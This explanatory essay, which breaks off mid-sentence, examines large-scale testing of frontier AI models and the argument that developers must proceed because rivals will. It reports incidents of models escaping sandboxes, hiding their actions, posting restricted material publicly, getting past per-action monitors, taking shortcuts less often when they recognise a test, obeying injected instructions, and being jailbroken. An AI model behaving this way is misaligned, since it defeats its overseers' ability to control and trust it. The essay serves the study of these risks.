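# Testing powerful AI systems at scale, and the argument that developers must proceed because rivals will

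## What does it mean to test AI at scale, and why do rivals enter into it?

Testing an AI system at scale means letting very large numbers of people use it and learning from what happens. These systems are mostly large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and can write, answer questions, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains such systems at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They test a new model before they sell it and keep learning about it afterwards from how the public uses it.

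Many people think testing powerful AI systems at scale is reckless. Quite a few of them also think it is unavoidable, because if one developer waits, another will go ahead. The *race argument* is that a developer or a nation should proceed with a dangerous technology because its rivals will do so anyway. Testing and rivalry are separate subjects, but a company has to consider both when it has tested a model as well as it knows how, suspects that it has missed something, and sees a competitor about to launch.

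### From training to general release

Anthropic's Mythos-class models are a good example of how a system reaches the public, because the company documented each stage, including what went badly.

*Pre-release testing* comes first. Before anyone else can use the system, staff and invited outsiders measure what it can do and deliberately attack it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the versions of September 2026, describes tests for help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran its own tests. In principle, nobody outside the company is exposed at this stage, but containment is imperfect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the class, reports that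 in about 0.01 per cent of training episodes the model got around network restrictions and reached the internet to find shortcuts for its task.

*Internal deployment*, the use of a system inside the company that built it, can begin well before release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. They use such models as agents, which run commands and change files on the company's own machines. Because the new model was so much more capable than its predecessor, Anthropic delayed this use for a 24-hour check, the first time it had done so. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, it replayed a week of real requests from the company's own coding tools. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

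The check missed the most serious problems. Over the following weeks, staff and monitoring software found a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model, in which it took reckless shortcuts to finish a job and, very rarely, hid what it had done. Anthropic acknowledges that the most worrying behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use, and gives three reasons. The automated tester could not convincingly simulate very long working sessions, the worst behaviours were so rare that finding them took a great many transcripts, and a small group of testers could not match the variety of work done across a whole company. A small pilot with outside partners turned up no serious incidents. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response to the incidents it had found, and it reports no misbehaviour of the same severity in the final version.

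Internal deployment is also when people outside the company are first exposed to the system's risks, though hardly any of them could know it. An agent with a network connection can affect them before the company has any customers for it. In one of the incidents, an early version of Mythos Preview put internal technical material on a public web page against the wishes of the employee it was working for. The damage in that case fell on Anthropic, but the same kind of action could harm people outside the company.

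In a *staged release*, a developer gives access to successively larger groups and decides at each step whether to go on, hold or withdraw. On 7 April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, under the name Project Glasswing. It limited access because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, an ability as useful to attackers as to defenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that its developer at first withheld from the public entirely. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 new organisations, according to the list of access steps on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. At this stage the risk falls on the partners and whoever depends on their systems, and Anthropic urged the partners not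 to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

*General release* makes a system available to anyone who signs up or pays, which exposes users to its mistakes and other people to what those users do with it. On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to the vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, went to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version in under three months. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong cyber skills, and Anthropic still had its own in November, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

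### What the developer learns afterwards

A company is running a test when it sets up its product to collect evidence about the product's own failures, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The model's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities and hand them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the classifiers as deliberately over-cautious at launch. They sometimes caught harmless requests, though on average they triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. How often they misfire depends on what ordinary people ask, and Anthropic planned to narrow them as it learned more. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, from business customers as well, so that it could study new attacks, such as those spread over many separate requests.

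Other lessons are unplanned. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards, though the British institute had made some progress towards one. Three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. It had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards in a narrower way. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it shut both models down for everybody. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the product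 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

How much danger the bypass revealed is debatable, and most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Still, the company trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and it restored access on 1 July. Even after thousands of hours of attacking the model, developers and governments had no agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others only after the shutdown.

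By September, Anthropic had used some of this in its next model, Fable 5.1, which launched with filters that raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Some developers make a policy of releasing gradually stronger systems and using each to make the next one safer, which they call *iterative deployment*. This depends on being able to withdraw a model after release. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off the same day because customers can reach it only through services that the company can shut off. A developer that publishes *open weights*, the numerical parameters of a model for anyone to download, cannot undo the release.

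### Karnofsky's minefield

In "Racing through a minefield" (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why a company with doubts about its model might not simply wait. He calls this difficulty the deployment problem, and imagines a company that has good reason to think it is about to build an extraordinarily powerful system. If it deploys the system hastily, it may cause a global catastrophe. If it moves too slowly, someone less careful may get ahead. Even if its own system turns out to be both powerful and safe, other people may still be building dangerous ones. Karnofsky compares this to a race across a minefield in which every player hopes to be ahead and a single mine is big enough to endanger them all.

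His argument depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that very capable systems may develop aims of their own and overpower humanity unless developers take special care to prevent it. The other is that the evidence will be ambiguous. Training that penalises bad behaviour may teach a system to conceal it, so a company can have a product that behaves well enough to sell without knowing whether it is safe.

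Karnofsky hopes that cautious AI developers will, at any given time, have enough combined power to contain incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by stopping those systems from doing catastrophic damage. If the cautious developers gave up AI development altogether, the incautious ones would probably end up with stronger systems. The cautious developers therefore have to move fast enough not to be overpowered, but slowly enough to avoid causing a catastrophe themselves. He writes that, in theory, a developer should deploy a system when not deploying it would be riskier. He adds that judging this requires information about the developer's own system and everyone else's that is very hard to get, and that people will lean towards believing their own system is the safe one.

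Much of what Karnofsky recommends would slow AI development, such as deals between companies, work on measuring and demonstrating the danger, and state-led monitoring of reckless projects. His argument is therefore far from a licence to race. He also doubts that watching systems in ordinary use would be enough to show whether they are dangerous in the way he fears. People who defend wide release as a kind of test have adopted his dilemma and added a claim about testing that he does not make.

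Developers describe the dilemma in similar terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while "building it too fast is reckless".

### The argument in numbered premises

Put together, the claims about testing and the claims about rivals make one argument:

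1. Some dangers of an AI system show only in wide use.
2. Wide use before anyone knows those dangers puts people at serious risk.
3. Rivals will release comparable systems whatever we do.
4. If they do, our holding back does not lower the total risk, or even raises it.

So we should proceed, as carefully as we can.

"We" means whichever developer or country is making the argument. Premises 1 and 2 alone create a dilemma, since the way to discover the dangers is to risk them. Someone who accepted only those two premises might well decide to keep the system in the laboratory. The claims about rivals take away that choice, because if premise 3 is true, the world will get somebody else's system even if we keep ours in the laboratory.

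Premise 4 is a claim about *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to what would exist without it. Suppose a rival's release, by itself, carries a 10 per cent chance of some disaster. If the chance is still 10 per cent when we release as well, holding back would not have reduced the risk. If our release lowers it to 8 per cent, perhaps because our model helps defenders fix the flaws that the rival's model can exploit, holding back would have left the risk two percentage points higher. If our release raises it to 12 per cent, premise 4 is false. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it objected to the June order. A good part of its case was that other models on the market could do what the bypass had made Fable 5 do.

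The argument comes in a commercial version and a national one, and people often run them together. Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI scientists about risk, noticed this in Time in 2023. The worry, as she reported it, is that if "we" don't sprint ahead, someone less responsible will, and "we" can mean Western researchers in general or the staff of one particular company. (Grace herself rejects the argument. She compares AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint on the theory that he can sprint more carefully than Bob.)

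In the commercial version of the argument, the rivals are other firms. Many of them operate under the same laws, so a single government could in principle restrain them all, and the fear is mainly that a careless firm will release an unsafe product. Two companies may both want to go slowly but race because each fears the other will. The best-known model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the national version, the rivals are other states, and no authority stands above them. The fear is also different, because someone who fears what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI will fear it even if that government's engineers test their systems scrupulously.

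The two versions also support different actions. A firm has to sell something to keep its customers, so the commercial version applies directly to general release. A state that wants to stay ahead of another needs the strongest systems, but it could have them without offering them to the public. In April and May, selected organisations used Mythos Preview to defend software while almost nobody else had access to it. An argument from national rivalry to release for hundreds of millions of people needs a further premise, such as that revenue from the public pays for the next model, or that wide use is the only way to find the faults.

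The conclusion has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, a developer is permitted to release a system because others would release it anyway. This may need only the milder half of premise 4, that holding back makes no difference. In the strong form, a careful developer has a duty to proceed. This needs the bolder half, that holding back makes things worse, and a moral premise missing from the numbered list, that one ought to reduce the total risk even if that means creating some of it oneself. "Our competitor launches next month, so we may launch too" is a commercial example of the weak form, and "The democracies must get there first" is a national example of the strong form. Evidence for one form is not automatically evidence for the other.

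Both depend heavily on what "as carefully as we can" means. In February 2026 the phrase covered a one-day check before Anthropic's staff began using a new model for work. By September Amodei still believed in the dilemma, but he was arguing that the industry had to slow down how quickly it makes its models more capable.

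## What can wide use reveal that tests before release cannot?

The race argument starts from the premise that some dangers of an AI system appear only in wide use. Tests before release can miss dangers because they include too few trials, the test cases differ from real use, users and attackers adapt, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Researchers have found methods that reduce some of these problems without releasing the system, so the strength of the premise depends on how well those methods work.

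### Too few trials

Suppose a developer runs n test conversations and none of them goes wrong. How high could the failure rate still be? If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, since at any higher rate a clean run would be an even bigger fluke. So we set

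(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

If 100,000 test conversations produce no failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. In a service that handles a billion conversations a day, that rate would still allow 30,000 failures a day. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has a (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90 per cent, chance of never appearing in 100,000 tests, but the same service would produce it about 1,000 times a day. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need about three million tests.

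A billion queries a day is a plausible round number. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the use of deployed language models at billions of queries a day, and the usual size of a test set at hundreds to thousands.

The classic statement of the problem is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (three divided by that rate). That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

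That is the best case, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate a fatality rate close to that of human drivers to within 20 per cent, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", and pointed out that the safer the cars get, the harder it is to measure how safe they are. Crashes and injuries are much easier to measure because they happen far more often than deaths. A few million miles could, in theory, show whether the cars cause more of them than human drivers do.

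Computers can run test conversations far faster than cars can drive, so the number of trials is probably the easiest of the four limits to raise. But the rule of three holds only if the trials are a fair sample of later use.

### Test cases unlike real use

A tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, scored lower in a later study than in its developer's tests. Epic, which sells software for electronic health records, checked the tool at three sites and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Researchers at the University of Michigan later measured an AUC of 0.63 using records from 38,455 hospital stays.

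In practice, the tool did worse than that number suggests. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), reports that it missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67 per cent, and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. On those figures, only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

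Epic had calculated its accuracy correctly, but for a different outcome. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies, covering more than 900,000 patients or stays, and found a combined score of 0.65. Epic's second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of four US health systems. Its accuracy still varied widely between institutions, and the study advises each hospital to check the tool on its own patients.

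This case supports realistic testing at least as much as it supports wide release. The tool was already in wide use, yet doctors at Michigan had thought it worked better than it did. The researchers found the fault by comparing its predictions with records of who had actually been ill, and a hospital could have done the same with old records before switching the alerts on.

### Users and attackers who adapt

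Even a realistic set of test cases goes out of date once people have the system. Customers try a more capable model on jobs they would never have given the old one, and attackers study its refusals and change their wording. The outcome of one use of the system can also affect another. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, whoever finds it can reuse it or post it for others, and the failure rate then depends on how many people want to use that prompt.

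Developers try to imitate this with automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, describes attackers that adjust each attempt based on the model's last answer. The model passes only if every attempt fails. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, also tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads while working. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra, down from 27 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

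That is a large improvement, but a determined criminal could make more than 15 attempts, and Gray Swan drew its attacks from collections made earlier in the year. The testers who attacked Fable 5 before launch missed the bypass that led to its shutdown in June.

### Models that recognise a test

Most tests are easy for AI systems to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as questions written like exam papers. Smaller systems can also recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 models with open weights and attributed the ability mainly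 to training in following instructions and less to size.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes what the model does. In November 2026 the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's newest public model a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line hardly affected the previous version, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

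A larger comparison from OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), had different results. It examined how six models handled warnings and restrictions in long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it a purpose for the test changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether that purpose was correct.

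The two findings may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment revealed both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour, which comes close to giving away the test's purpose.

If so, test recognition makes both good and bad results hard to interpret, and Astra's testers had trouble with both. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Britain's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack forbidden targets in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra had often considered that the targets might not be real, so the institute could not tell how far the result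 would apply to real ones.

Developers can count how often a model mentions tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, compares this rate in safety tests and real traffic, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic also looks for signs of recognition inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic connected such signs to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but gave almost no estimate of what the model would otherwise have chosen.

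Running more tests of the same kind can address a shortage of trials, but it does not help if a model can recognise that it is being tested. Test recognition is therefore a stronger reason to study real use than the shortage of trials.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed, but Jones and colleagues estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model produces the bad behaviour in reply. They either repeat the query many times or calculate the chance from the probabilities the model assigns to words. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will almost always look safe in a single trial, but its elicitation probability is 0.001.

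They then rank the queries by elicitation probability and look at how steeply it rises near the top. With 1,000 test queries, they can see the thresholds for the worst 1 per cent and the worst 0.1 per cent. A service that receives 100,000 queries will also get about one from the worst 0.001 per cent, and a set of 1,000 is unlikely to contain any of those.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that the rise is regular enough to extend. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query in n, then the quantity −log(−log p) goes up in roughly a straight line as log n goes up. The researchers fit that line to the ten worst test queries and read off the value for a much larger n. From the forecast they can also estimate the chance of at least one failure in the whole service, which is

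1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the elicitation probability of one query. This can be high even when every single p is low.

They tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, with machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safe to release. The method also predicted how readily a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under thousands of different set-up instructions, with an average error of about five percentage points. Those questions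 were multiple-choice, though, and a model may act differently when it isn't given a list of options.

If forecasts are only accurate to within a factor of ten, a forecast of 100 failures a day is consistent with anything from 10 to 1,000. The line is based on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can change its slope. The researchers checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, so extending the line to billions of queries means assuming that the trend continues. Most importantly, they assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers would not adapt. The method addresses the shortage of trials but not the other three problems.

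*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends the approach with a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query. It used 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 queries to forecast the risk in the rest. All the queries were paraphrases of the same 309 originals, so they covered a narrow range compared with what the public asks.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how a developer that already has users can get more realistic test cases from their conversations. The developer takes a large random sample of conversations with the previous model, deletes the last reply in each and has the unreleased model write a new one. Another AI model then grades the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for unknown ones. The developer uses the share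 of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, then grades real conversations in the same way after the release to check the forecast.

OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who had allowed it and with identifying details removed. Because the tests replayed real conversations, they were hard to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of the replays as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic.

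The typical forecast was good. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7. Williams and colleagues found that when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7 of the 13.

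For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcome. A simple forecast that nothing would change did surprisingly well against replay, which was closer in 11 of the 20 categories and had no better an average score. But replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had really changed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

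The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and calculate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Both results are encouraging, but the researchers worked them out afterwards.

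Agents are harder to replay because what an agent does next depends on files and websites as they were at the time. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore uses another model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and gives it a copy of the original code and transcript. In an early trial, a judge model picked the imitation as the real thing 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

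The figure for Astra was 42.6 per cent. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks. The rate in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models, was 0.76 per cent. Replay may be less effective at hiding a test than the GPT-5.2 results suggested.

Replays can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets for their forecasts from past usage, which would combine the two methods and might reveal some of these failures.

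New behaviour by users is harder to overcome, because old conversations do not contain the requests that people will make once a model can do more. OpenAI's version also generates only one reply, so it cannot show how the user would have reacted to it.

Finally, the method needs real conversations, which the developers keep private. When Williams and colleagues tried it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A company that has never released anything has no conversations of its own to replay. Replay reduces how much a developer has to learn from each new release, but it relies on conversations recorded during earlier releases.

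### Slow, collective and unreported harms

Both methods grade one reply, or one agent's run, at a time. Some harms do not show up in any single reply. A student might get correct and courteous help with every assignment for two years and learn less as a result. To detect that, someone would have to follow students for a long time and compare them with similar students who did not use AI. Wide use does not provide that comparison group, and can make one harder to find because nearly everyone soon uses AI.

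Tests before release also cannot reveal interactions among many systems. A replay changes one model and holds everything around it fixed, whereas a release changes what thousands of other agents encounter at the same time. OpenAI has begun to test small parts of this. In one of its experiments, an agent with a browsing task came across a simulated message board with instructions to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI's measurements did not cover agents contacting other agents that worked for the same person, which staff had already noticed in internal use.

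Some harms also go unreported. Even car crashes, which involve police and insurers, are badly undercounted. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures understate crashes by 60 per cent and injuries by 25 per cent. Someone who acts on a chatbot's bad advice may never connect the advice with what happened later, let alone tell the company, and the developer usually sees only the conversation. By contrast, the hospital that used Epic's sepsis tool kept a record of every patient, whether or not an alert had sounded, so the Michigan researchers could count the cases the tool had missed.

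## Does gradual release make later systems safer?

OpenAI replays old conversations to test new models, using one release to make the next one safer. Its broader doctrine of iterative deployment is based on the same idea, and OpenAI defends it as a safety measure as well as a way to get products to customers.

### OpenAI's doctrine

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out the case for gradual release in 2023. It defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to deploy weaker systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios and to let people adapt while the stakes were fairly low. It said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits.

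The fullest version is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025. The company explains there that it used to picture AGI as a sudden leap. A developer could prepare for a leap only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld GPT-2. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The reasoning has four steps:

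1. AI improves continuously, without sudden leaps.
2. Today's system therefore resembles tomorrow's closely enough to teach us about it.
3. By correcting small errors in today's system, developers learn to avoid large ones in tomorrow's.
4. Society needs time to adapt, and a series of modest releases provides it.

OpenAI itself calls the lessons of earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might limit access to trusted users, or release only things the AI had developed, not the AI itself. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy on which dangers it tests for and how it responds, requires safeguards before the company releases any model with a "High" level of dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level it requires them during development too, so OpenAI does not rely on learning from release for the gravest dangers. GPT-6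 Astra became the first model to reach the Critical level, for cybersecurity, in September 2026.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the 2025 statement was too permissive. He argued that it biases the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That would be an odd standard for gradual release, which assumes that some of the evidence arrives only after a model is released.

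OpenAI reaffirmed iterative deployment in 2026, but with more conditions. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that iterative deployment was one of the most important things the company had figured out, but not the only safety strategy. He expected periods when developers would have to solve serious problems before going further. In September OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model, which had become more persistent, "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

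The largest change came on 30 November, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check. Still, a developer would have to show that it is ready before it moves up a level, whereas under the 2025 statement it releases a system and learns how to make the next one safe. Experience with earlier releases could be part of the evidence that it is ready.

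### Errors that teach and errors that don't

Learning by release works best when somebody notices the error, the damage is limited, the developer can undo it, and the lesson still holds for a stronger model. The false alarms from Fable 5's filters met all these conditions. Anthropic could see them in its traffic, they did customers little harm, and the company could correct them both centrally and in the next model.

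Suppose a model's safeguards fail and someone uses its help to create and release a new pathogen. The developer may not know until people fall ill, most of the victims will never have used the model, and switching it off will not stop an epidemic. The developer would learn something useful for the next model, but that would not justify the harm.

If a model has open weights, its developer can't fix or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. When researchers find a way past the safeguards, the developer can fix only the next model. The old copies stay in use, and their owners can retrain them to remove their safeguards. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can instead change it for everyone or withdraw it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, therefore thinks that a developer that keeps the weights to itself can release models far more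 aggressively and still be responsible.

Even a closed trial can have effects that nobody can undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to share its results only inside the company, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries credited the model's method. The post revealed only a better training schedule, but closing it would have helped just as little if it had contained a working attack on widely used software.

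Gradual release suits common, noticeable faults in a model that the developer can switch off, such as false alarms, clumsy refusals and many kinds of bad advice. It also suits misuse that does modest damage per attempt. It is poorly suited to mass-casualty weapons, open weights with dangerous abilities, and slow harms that nobody connects with the product.

### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

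Even where errors are small and reversible, lessons from earlier systems have to apply to later ones. OpenAI expects them to because progress is continuous. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, disputes what the word "continuous" establishes. MIRI points out that in AI forecasting it usually means that progress follows the trend line of past data, which can be smooth but very steep.

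A steady improvement can also produce an abrupt change in what a system is able to do. Suppose a dangerous task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model succeeds at each one independently with probability p. Its chance of completing the task is p^20:

- at p = 0.80, about 1 per cent;
- at p = 0.95, about 36 per cent;
- at p = 0.99, about 82 per cent.

A model that already does well on tests of single steps could improve only somewhat on them while going from almost always failing whole tasks to completing them fairly reliably, possibly between one release and the next.

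Mowshowitz gives a similar warning about "phase changes". An AI that needs a person for one last step is of limited use, and he expects a great deal to change when it no longer does. He thinks several OpenAI releases, including GPT-4 and the company's first reasoning model, o1, were plausibly such jumps. He worries most about jumps where safety methods stop working just as greater ability makes their failure more dangerous. He supports iterative deployment for present systems, provided developers also use it to work out when to stop.

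What OpenAI had learned from earlier models was not enough for the more persistent model that broke out to post its contest results. OpenAI had trained this model to work alone for very long periods. When its predecessors ran into a restriction, they usually stopped and went back to the user, but this model often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, and the model got past one of them through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

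OpenAI takes the episode as support for iterative deployment, with some justification. Only some staff had access, and the company was monitoring them. It paused the trial, built new tests from the incidents, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor. Because this was a limited trial inside the company, it is good evidence for small, supervised steps but offers little support for releasing a system straight to the public.

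OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubts that the steps will stay small. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he compares the next few years with the three since OpenAI's first promising results with reasoning models, and expects jumps "of equal or larger magnitude". He also thinks the basic difficulty of alignment is that a system may not apply what it learned in training to unfamiliar situations. His example is a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. OpenAI learned from the attack which parts of the training had carried over.

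### The first system that could win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a more basic objection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Every AI system so far has been too weak to overpower humanity, so people have survived its failures and tried again. If a system with the wrong aims is strong enough, there will be no second try. The methods for controlling it have to work the first time, but their inventors will have tested them only on systems too weak to take over. Continuous progress does not solve this problem, because however small the steps are, one system will be the first that can overpower humanity.

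The difficulty is partly one of evidence. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has hostile aims and is hiding them until it can succeed. If a hostile model would behave just as well as a friendly one for now, a billion harmless conversations leave the figure at 10 per cent, since we would have seen the same thing either way. The conversations tell us something only if a hostile model would sometimes give itself away. If it had a 50 per cent chance of doing so and we saw nothing, the figure would fall to

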